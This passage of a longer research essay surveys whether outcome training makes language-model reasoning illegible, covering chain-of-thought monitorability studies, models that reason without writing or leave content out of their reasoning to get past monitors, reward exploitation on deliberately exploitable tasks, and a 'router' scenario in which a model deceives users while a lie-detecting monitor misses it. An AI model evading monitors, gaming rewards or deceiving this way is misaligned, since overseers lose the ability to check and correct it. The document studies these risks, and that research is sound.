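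The models wrote ordinary chess English, and they learned to solve tactical puzzles, whose solutions strong players can usually explain. But the text was unfaithful, so a reader who trusted it would have learned little about why the models chose their moves.

### When outcome training makes reasoning more informative

Outcome training doesn't always have this effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models through 800 steps of RLVR and measured monitorability, meaning how well another model can tell from the chain of thought what influenced the answer. In most of their tests, they added a hint to the question that sometimes changed the answer, and a monitor checked the reasoning for signs of the hint's influence.

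The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random averages at most 0.25.

Averaged over both models, training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, after which it fell by 0.04. Training on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 in the same period and by another 0.09 afterwards. The early gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Xiong and colleagues took the highest score within the first 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Training on science alone made the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, less monitorable on several tests. That model's highest score with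 the full mixture was 0.63, about what a monitor would get if it correctly classified 80% of influenced answers and 80% of uninfluenced ones.

The paper attributes the gains in monitorability to less varied answers and more attention to the question while the model writes, which fits the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens what a model already does. The final answer did not come to depend more on the reasoning, so the text can become more informative to a monitor without having more influence on the answer. Gains in ability did not reliably predict gains in monitorability, and for some models and subjects the two moved in opposite directions.

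Allowing the models to write more during training tended to reduce the gains, even where it improved their answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. These results are compatible because the first is about the length allowed during training, while the second is about how much a model writes after training.

Developers may also be able to train directly for informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model says yes and no equally often and its reasoning always reveals which is coming, the mutual information is one bit. The extra stage improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning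 less informative, for example by compressing it. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. However, it encourages informative reasoning more than human-readable reasoning, because a model could in principle also earn the reward by using a private code that always revealed the answer.

### Reasoning that is no longer written down

The small models in these experiments still needed to write to solve hard problems, but this is becoming less true of the most capable models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined what a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the content of its reasoning when asked to. Both abilities make a chain of thought less dependable as evidence.

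Wang, Low and colleagues traced the two abilities, reasoning without writing and controlling written reasoning, mostly to different parts of a model's development. Models reasoned better without writing when their base models predicted text better, and after some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write. An earlier OpenAI post had a more optimistic title, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

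The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found the same trend. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) presents the findings for a wider audience.

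According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, and did so without any written working. Earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they also got past monitors more often than earlier models did.

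A student can usually write out the solution to a problem that takes them 40 minutes. The model's unwritten solution may be similar or quite different, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone. AISI's result therefore shows that a reader can lose access to an important part of a model's reasoning, but not that the missing part would be incomprehensible.

The link between outcome training and less readable reasoning is also weaker than it first seems. If better pretraining is what lets models reason without writing, much of the recent loss of readable reasoning would have happened whatever training followed. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that models with better pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing. That evidence is correlational, and newer models usually differ in many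 ways at once. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. This design allows more computation for each token the model writes and is a step toward neuralese, in which numbers replace written words.

Pachocki reports a similar decline from inside OpenAI. The essay gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
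2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's report on the model, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Pachocki still considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can apparently become better behaved and harder to check at the same time.

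Pachocki also describes how outcome training could make reasoning less trustworthy while leaving it readable. A model that starts out with seemingly aligned thoughts and then trains on very hard objectives can learn motivated reasoning, bending those thoughts as needed to reach the goal. Every sentence might be clear, and the text might even help produce the action, but its conclusions would depend more on the reward than on the stated principles.

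Another remark in the essay comes closer to premise 3. Pachocki writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a network, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". That applies to large networks in general, including base models, so it doesn't show that outcome training is the cause.

### Training that stores its lessons in words

In these studies, outcome training produced odd notation and unfaithful reasoning, and recent models left more of their reasoning unwritten. The studies don't directly test whether models learn strategies that humans can't describe. One way to look for such strategies is to use a training method that stores everything it learns in words, and measure how much performance is lost.

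Prompt optimisation keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes only its written instructions. In GEPA, one such method, a language model reviews earlier attempts, rewrites the instructions, and keeps versions that earn more reward. Whatever the model learns this way has to be in the instructions, where a person can read it, rather than spread over billions of parameters as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

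Researchers compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable. One task rewarded a model for following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Another rewarded agreement with false ideas, but only when the user seemed trusting. In the third, a model built chains of linked words and then assessed its own work, and could score better by not mentioning flaws. GEPA's instructions described the exploit in a clear majority of the cases where they led to frequent exploitation. Reinforcement learning produced models that exploited the rewards about as often, but they mentioned the exploit less consistently in their chains of thought.

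The researchers chose tasks on which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning in writing, so the exploitation was harder to detect from the chain of thought. Still, instructions are more practical to inspect, because a person has to read only one document for a whole training run. Deleting the harmful parts of the instructions generally reduced the exploitation and kept the useful advice, though some of the remaining text looked harmless but still encouraged exploitation indirectly. Instructions can also omit an exploit that the model already used before training.

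On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions produced as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some of what the model learned in training may be hard to put into words, which would be consistent with premise 3. But GEPA may also be worse at finding good strategies, since it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. Showing GEPA examples of a reinforcement-trained model's behavior closed part of the gap, even without that model's chain of thought. So at least part of the gap came from strategies that GEPA could put into words once it had examples of them.

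## Whether a trained model still works with concepts from human text

A strategy may not appear in a chain of thought or in a set of GEPA instructions, but researchers can also look inside the network. If outcome training leads to strategies that nobody can describe, some of the computation behind them should differ from what the base model learned from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) gives the most developed argument that this computation doesn't differ much.

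### The Assistant as a character

To predict text well, a base model has to model the people who wrote it and the characters they wrote about. In one example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A network can't continue that story plausibly without representing what David wants. Marks and colleagues call such a simulated character a persona. Post-training, which covers every stage after pretraining, then mostly refines the persona that users talk to, the Assistant, by strengthening some of its traits and weakening others.

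If this model is right, training a language model on a given answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

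If the persona selection model is right, dangerous behavior should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The network should also represent deception by the Assistant much as it represents deception by people in its training text, so researchers could use that text to build deception detectors. This directly challenges premise 4, that alignment methods based on human concepts fail.

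It is a less direct challenge to premise 3, because it concerns a character's motives rather than its methods. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant's intentions to be human-like, but they think how well it carries them out depends on the underlying network's abilities. They use this distinction to explain blunders that no educated person would make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The distinction also allows for methods that no person could follow. For example, a friendly persona that wanted to win a chess endgame might play a 500-move tablebase line.

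### Why training might reuse what is already there

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas account for most of what an AI assistant does. One is the elicitation argument, that models learn little that is fundamentally new after pretraining. A base model has read good and bad code and can write both, but it often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common. Post-training makes the good code more likely. This is the sharpening hypothesis again, and Marks and colleagues call the evidence for it poorly understood because the findings seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues found small models apparently learning to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

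The other is the reuse argument, which says that post-training can easily adapt a base model's existing ability to simulate many kinds of agent pursuing many kinds of goal. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations with users and mostly rewards behavior that a knowledgeable, helpful person might show. Adjusting an existing persona is therefore a much smaller change than building a new goal-directed system. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands instead of growing a new limb each time.

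Marks and colleagues concede that reward alone can produce goal-directed behavior without any persona. Networks that started from random parameters became superhuman at Go and chess with no human text or games to draw on, so their agency must be of another kind. Marks and colleagues call it "shoggoth-like", after the shapeless monster AI researchers use to depict an alien mind behind a friendly mask. The persona selection model therefore depends on pretraining having supplied a better starting point than random parameters.

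An agent with an inhuman origin can still use some ideas that people recognise. AlphaZero had no human persona, yet probes found many human chess concepts in its network. A model with a human-like persona can also use methods that people don't recognise, so losing the persona would harm legibility less than it might seem.

### Features before and after training

Much of the evidence inside language models comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

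$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in activation space, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps almost all the $f_i$ at zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature and guess its meaning from the texts in which it is strongest. One feature might be active in sarcastic remarks, another in descriptions of secrecy.

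Researchers can compare a model before and after post-training by fitting the autoencoder to the base model and then applying it to the trained one. If it still reconstructs the activations well, the trained model still uses roughly the same set of directions. Marks and colleagues report that such autoencoders usually transfer well, in several published studies and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Minder and colleagues (2025) found some features specific to the post-trained model, though they made up less than 1% of the total. Such features often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

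Good transfer is evidence against post-training replacing a model's concepts wholesale. It is much weaker evidence about strategies, because a new strategy can combine old features, as AlphaZero's bishop detour combined ordinary chess ideas. A small share of new features could also still have a large effect. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, 1% would be 1,000, and these could matter mainly on a few very hard problems that hardly influence an average over ordinary text. Several of the studies also date from 2024, when RLVR was still a small final step in training.

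Other experiments test whether these features drive behavior. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and broke the "evil" direction down into smaller features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant axis" with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. This axis already existed in the base models.

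These results show that training can change a model's character through concepts from human text. The evidence is strong because researchers changed the features and saw the behavior change. But the results concern character traits, and most of the training was on written examples. They may not apply when a model learns a better way to search for a proof, since that may not change its character at all.

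Marks and colleagues also warn that features a model inherits from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns during post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find inherited features, and the evidence would favor the persona selection model even if much of the new computation did not correspond to human concepts.

A readable feature may also reflect nothing the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and similar methods gave plausible explanations of networks that had random parameters and had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a faulty statistical analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Changing a feature and measuring the effect guards against this error better than only labelling the feature, but Méloux and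 colleagues report that some causal methods have failed in the same way.

### Following one concept through training

Comparing only the base and finished models can miss changes during training, so *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) follows a single internal representation through 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved during RLVR training. The paper uses school word problems from GSM8K for its tests.

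Bangera and Gupta took problems the model had solved correctly and planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step of each solution, for instance by adding 3 to one of the numbers. The model then continued from that step. They trained probes to tell from the activations whether a solution contained such a mistake. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a random solution with a planted mistake as more likely to contain one than a random clean solution, so guessing would score 0.5.

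For the added 3, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 stages, a range within the measurement error, with no clear trend. Two other kinds of mistake gave similar results. A probe for telling early versions of the model from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the reasoning. So the method could detect a change from training, but it found one only at the final answer.

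Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR makes the model "lead with its best thinking" and doesn't change what that thinking is. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that this model's representation of simple arithmetic mistakes stayed about the same. Accuracy on the first try rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little new thinking to find. The earliest version had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the experiment couldn't detect changes before that point. The probes tested for a concept the researchers had chosen in advance, so they could have missed an unfamiliar strategy that left the model's representation of arithmetic mistakes unchanged.

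The paper also says that a rise in pass@256, from 94.5% to 96.9%, proves that the knowledge was already there. The high starting figure suggests that the model could already solve nearly all the problems. The rise, if anything, suggests that the model learned something new, but it amounts to only three more of the 128 problems solved, which could easily be luck.

### How much of the network changes

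If outcome training changed only a small part of a network, that might suggest it mostly redirects what the network already contains. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of ten publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, some of it on human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed noticeably. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% had not, even after more than 8,000 steps of large-scale training. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

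In one test, researchers repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting model was almost identical to the first trained model and did slightly better on MATH500, answering 72.2% correctly instead of 69.8%. The other parameters had evidently contributed very little to what the model learned.

But the 14% of parameters that changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still about 94 billion, out of 671 billion. These parameters were also spread across nearly every part of the network, rather than confined to one part that researchers could study separately.

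The shares depend on what counts as a change. Most of these models store parameters in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so if training moves a parameter from 1 to 1.003, the stored value is still 1. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored any difference smaller than 0.00001, which would hide a 5% change in a parameter of 0.0001.

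Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test that accounts for each parameter's size. Between 36% and 92% of parameters were unchanged after RLVR. The lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from the two models that had ProRL's longer and more varied training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes every update larger, most of the apparent stability disappeared. They conclude that the parameters appear stable because many updates are too small to store.

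The larger changes still follow a pattern. Five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed overlapping sets of parameters. In one layer, about 58% of the parameters that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% by chance. RLVR also tended to change the directions in which the network's weight matrices act most strongly much less than fine-tuning on examples did. Zhu and colleagues think the pretrained network itself causes this pattern. They also cite a 2025 report by Schulman in which reinforcement learning worked about as well when the change to each weight matrix was limited to the product of two lists of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that replaces nearly 17 million adjustable numbers with 8,192.

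This evidence fits the view that outcome training builds on the pretrained network and leaves its main structure in place, but none of it measures legibility. The size of a change to a program does not determine how much its behavior changes, and counting the changed parameters in a model cannot show whether a person could describe what they do.

### When the two reasons weaken

An outcome reward reinforces whatever works, whether or not any character in human text would do it. Early in reinforcement learning, the easiest way for a model to score better may be to become a more careful version of the Assistant. Much more training may exhaust those improvements and start to reinforce patterns that belong to no persona. If so, the persona selection model could describe today's models well but fail for models trained much longer, and nobody knows how much training that would take.

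*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes how this might begin. A model can reason in a simple way by writing an answer, writing "wait", writing a different answer, and picking the better one after a few rounds. This loop doesn't depend on a persona, which affects only which answers the model considers and which one it picks. If a robot is fetching coffee and a baby is in its way, a friendly persona won't suggest kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea after considering the consequences. Reinforcement learning could make the loop far more efficient, until it resembles the tree search AlphaGo used to find move 37. A human-like persona could then direct a search whose results are strange to humans.

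Marks and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that far more post-training would make models less like their base models and give non-persona agency more chance to develop, which would weaken the elicitation argument. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they report, as an impression rather than a measurement, that they had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave.

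The reuse argument would weaken if the tasks stopped resembling anything a person does. Marks and colleagues give the examples of training a model on genomic data or industrial sensor readings, or having it run equipment in hundreds of factories at once. No character in human text does such work, so adapting one might no longer be the easiest way to learn the task. On the other hand, each generation of models learns from text about earlier ones, so the "AI assistant" persona may become richer over time, with abilities that no human character has.

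Mathematics and programming, where developers use RLVR most, fall somewhere in between. People have written a great deal about both, which favors reuse of human concepts. But automatic checkers let a model practise them for much longer than it could practise tasks that need human judgement.

### A simple switch between personas

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much the Assistant explains, and don't claim that it explains everything. At one end, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs simulated characters, and every goal belongs to one of them. In other versions, a hidden human-like character plays the Assistant, or the Assistant is an honest character in a story that is heading toward a bad outcome.

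One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than answer it. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model wrote the two results about equally often. Post-training had changed what the network predicts even when the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's preferences may have carried over into other text, so they don't treat this as evidence of a separate agent.

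What they call the router view falls in between. In this view, post-training creates a fairly simple mechanism that selects which persona to run. For example, if developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch personas until it finds one that a particular user responds to. The whole system would then pursue engagement, although none of its personas had that goal.

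Their other example involves deception. A base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, who knows about the Games but denies it. Or it could simulate Bob for questions about the Olympics and Alice for everything else. Bob's denials would be true, so the system would deceive the user without either persona lying.

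A monitor that looks for the network's representation of lying might catch the dishonest Alice but miss the switch to Bob. Premise 4 could then be true and premise 3 false, because the strategy that defeats the monitor can be described in one sentence. Marks and colleagues expect routers to remain simple compared with the personas they select, and to pursue goals that developers could predict from the training. But if a router chose among hundreds of personas using thousands of small cues, every message might sound like an ordinary person while the pattern of choices had no short description. That would be a low-level strategy built entirely from human-like parts. Marks and colleagues offer the router as a possibility and don't report having found one.

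### Doing without a full account

A complete explanation of a trained network would show whether it contained a router, a search or something stranger. For a long time, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to produce one. In December 2026, Lindsey, who also helped write *The Persona Selection Model*, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult to reach, and partial answers had become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

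Translating activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers checked these findings by other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors on its models that are based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Training rewards the two copies for accurate recovery, not for true or clear descriptions, so in principle they could develop a code that reads like an explanation but means something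 else.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers were wrong to conclude from early evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have in common, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that single neurons are mostly inactive, have short descriptions and behave predictably. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' workings.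 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, a strategy may involve millions of them. A description of every neuron would be very useful for finding the parts of a strategy, but the whole strategy might still have no short explanation, as with the 200-terabyte proof.

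Nobody can yet settle premise 3 by inspecting a network. If researchers find a readable explanation of one strategy and confirm it by changing the features involved, they have shown that this strategy is legible, but failing to find one may only mean that their tools are too weak. A more informative experiment would apply natural language autoencoders to many saved versions of one model, from the base model through very long outcome training. If the activations became harder to reconstruct from plain-language descriptions as training went on, especially on problems that only the later versions could solve, that would be evidence that training was moving the model away from concepts people can put into words.

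## Unexpected results in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to see whether outcome training takes language models beyond human practice, because programs can check proofs and experts know the usual approaches. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. By the end of November, however, language models had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős and proved the Unique Games conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Whether any of these results counts as a move 37 depends on how the proof works, since ordinary ideas can also lead to a surprising answer.

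### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row make 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing makes 12. In a large square grid, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so there are about $2n$ pairs.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a step of three spaces across and four up has length 1, and so does a step of five spaces across. There are 12 steps of length 1, which makes about $6n$ pairs. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{1105}$, there are 32 steps of length 1 and about $16n$ pairs, as long as the grid is much wider than the steps.

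The number 1,105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17. The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Each of the three primes has two factors among these numbers, such as $2+i$ and $2-i$ for 5. Multiplying together one factor of each prime gives eight possible products, and rotating each product by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives 32 steps. Another prime would double the number of steps, but the next suitable one is 29, so the grid would need many more points.

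With the best choice of spacing, Erdős got $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number, and most experts agreed. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to $n^{4/3}$, which is far above Erdős's count and so did not rule out a counterexample.

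On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found one. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for mathematics. The model kept a fixed set of primes and enlarged the number system instead. A number field consists of the rational numbers, some extra numbers such as $i$ or $\sqrt{5}$, and everything that arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is the number of rational numbers needed to specify one element, which is two for $a + bi$. In suitable fields, the same few primes have more factors as the degree grows, so there are many more combinations to choose from.

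The whole numbers of such a field form a lattice, or regular grid, in a space with as many dimensions as the degree. Flattening a piece of this lattice onto the plane gives the set of points. Suppose that for degree $d$ there are $n = A^d$ points, and each has on average $B^d$ neighbours at distance 1, with $B$ greater than 1. The number of pairs is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,A^d B^d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{\,1 + \log B/\log A}$$

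The extra exponent, $\log B / \log A$, no longer shrinks as the number of points grows. If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, it would stay at about 0.1. The gain disappears if the lattice becomes too sparse as the degree rises, but a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, gives an infinite sequence of fields in which the lattice stays dense enough.

### How people missed it and then improved it

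*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, contains a shorter proof and their individual comments. They trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different problem, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers of fields with the required primes. Other researchers had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit to produce unit distances.

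Mathematicians had a good mathematical reason for missing this. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another field and take more and more points from it. The main term is the same as Erdős's for any one field, so changing fields does not seem likely to help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found that a "very scary dynamic" because the competing quantities are so hard to keep track of.

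Thomas Bloom adds that to find the counterexample, a person would have needed to work seriously on the problem, doubt Erdős's conjecture, persist with other number fields and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of experts like the one that studied the model's counterexample would have found one if it had spent as long searching. But such a group would not have come together to search without the model's result.

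These comments describe something like move 37. In both cases a machine pursued an option that most experts would have dismissed, since Go players had good reasons to avoid a shoulder hit on the fifth line and mathematicians had good reasons to avoid this construction. The counterexample is stronger evidence of superhuman performance than move 37, because it beat a record that people had failed to improve for 80 years. But humans can also read the proof, which Arul Shankar calls "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

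The written reasoning that OpenAI released is also readable. The model wrote that the best arrangements might need number fields of enormous degree and that this could be a source of counterexamples, then concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." According to Shankar, it mostly tried to build a counterexample, and once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. However, outside experts saw only an edited version of the chain of thought, which may be clearer than the original.

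People understood the proof quickly. Scientific American dates the model's discovery to about two weeks before the announcement. By the announcement, the nine mathematicians had checked the proof and reduced it to a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow. For example, Sawin noticed that one prime, such as 101, could replace the several carefully balanced primes the model had used.

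The companion paper's version gives an extra exponent of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised this to 0.014 by sharpening every step, and is about as long as the original paper. Ignoring constants, $n^{0.014}$ reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points. With the smaller exponent, the number of points needed would have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

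### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games conjecture is a better candidate for an alien idea. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. Suppose there are many variables, each with a value from 0 to 999, and each constraint fixes the difference between two of them, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 999. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because choosing one value determines the values connected to it. The conjecture is that when the best assignment satisfies only, say, 99% of the constraints, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, given enough possible values for each variable. This means that a fast method for finding one would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

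Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for many years, never doubted that it was true, but many of her colleagues did. *The Mathocalypse*, a post by her husband (Aaronson, 2026), includes her reaction to the October 2026 proof. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, which writes an answer redundantly so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike the codes that specialists normally use. She called it "some alien craziness", but expected people to learn a lot from it.

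The rest of the proof is more familiar, because the model supplied a missing part for an approach that people had largely built. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the new tools in OpenAI's October release, explains that the model's test adds random noise in an unusual way. The noise rarely affects an honest answer, but it limits the ways a dishonest one can pass, so an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra applies unchanged. Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but couldn't combine them with the rest of the argument.

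People were also inventing new codes, so a strange new code was not in itself a departure from human practice. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had used one to prove the 4-to-1 games conjecture, a related result that is weaker than OpenAI's. They hurried to publish when rumours of OpenAI's result reached Minzer on September 11, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Their 95-page paper appeared three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

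Much of the difficulty in reading the AI proof came from how it was written. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, because it had irrelevant citations and used earlier work without explanation. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the new test guarantees, it answered by combining claims from across the paper. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a report that Anthropic's Claude produced a better-written version on request. Bad exposition can make an ordinary idea look incomprehensible. In a smaller case of this, *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026) describes ChatGPT's proof of one theorem as "not readily understandable" and rewrites it to make it more accessible.

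Moshkovitz's comments are good evidence that the construction was new, but weaker evidence that people can't understand it. She made them on the day of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. Fan Hui was also baffled when he first saw move 37, but later explained it in ordinary Go terms.

### Familiar ideas in new combinations

The same release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. These zeros are complex numbers, written $a + bi$, where $a$ is the real part. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero, apart from a well-understood set, has real part exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that the real parts of these zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

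Mathematicians had long expected that proving even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, would require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof used none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the result, calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Human experts understood the proof within two weeks.

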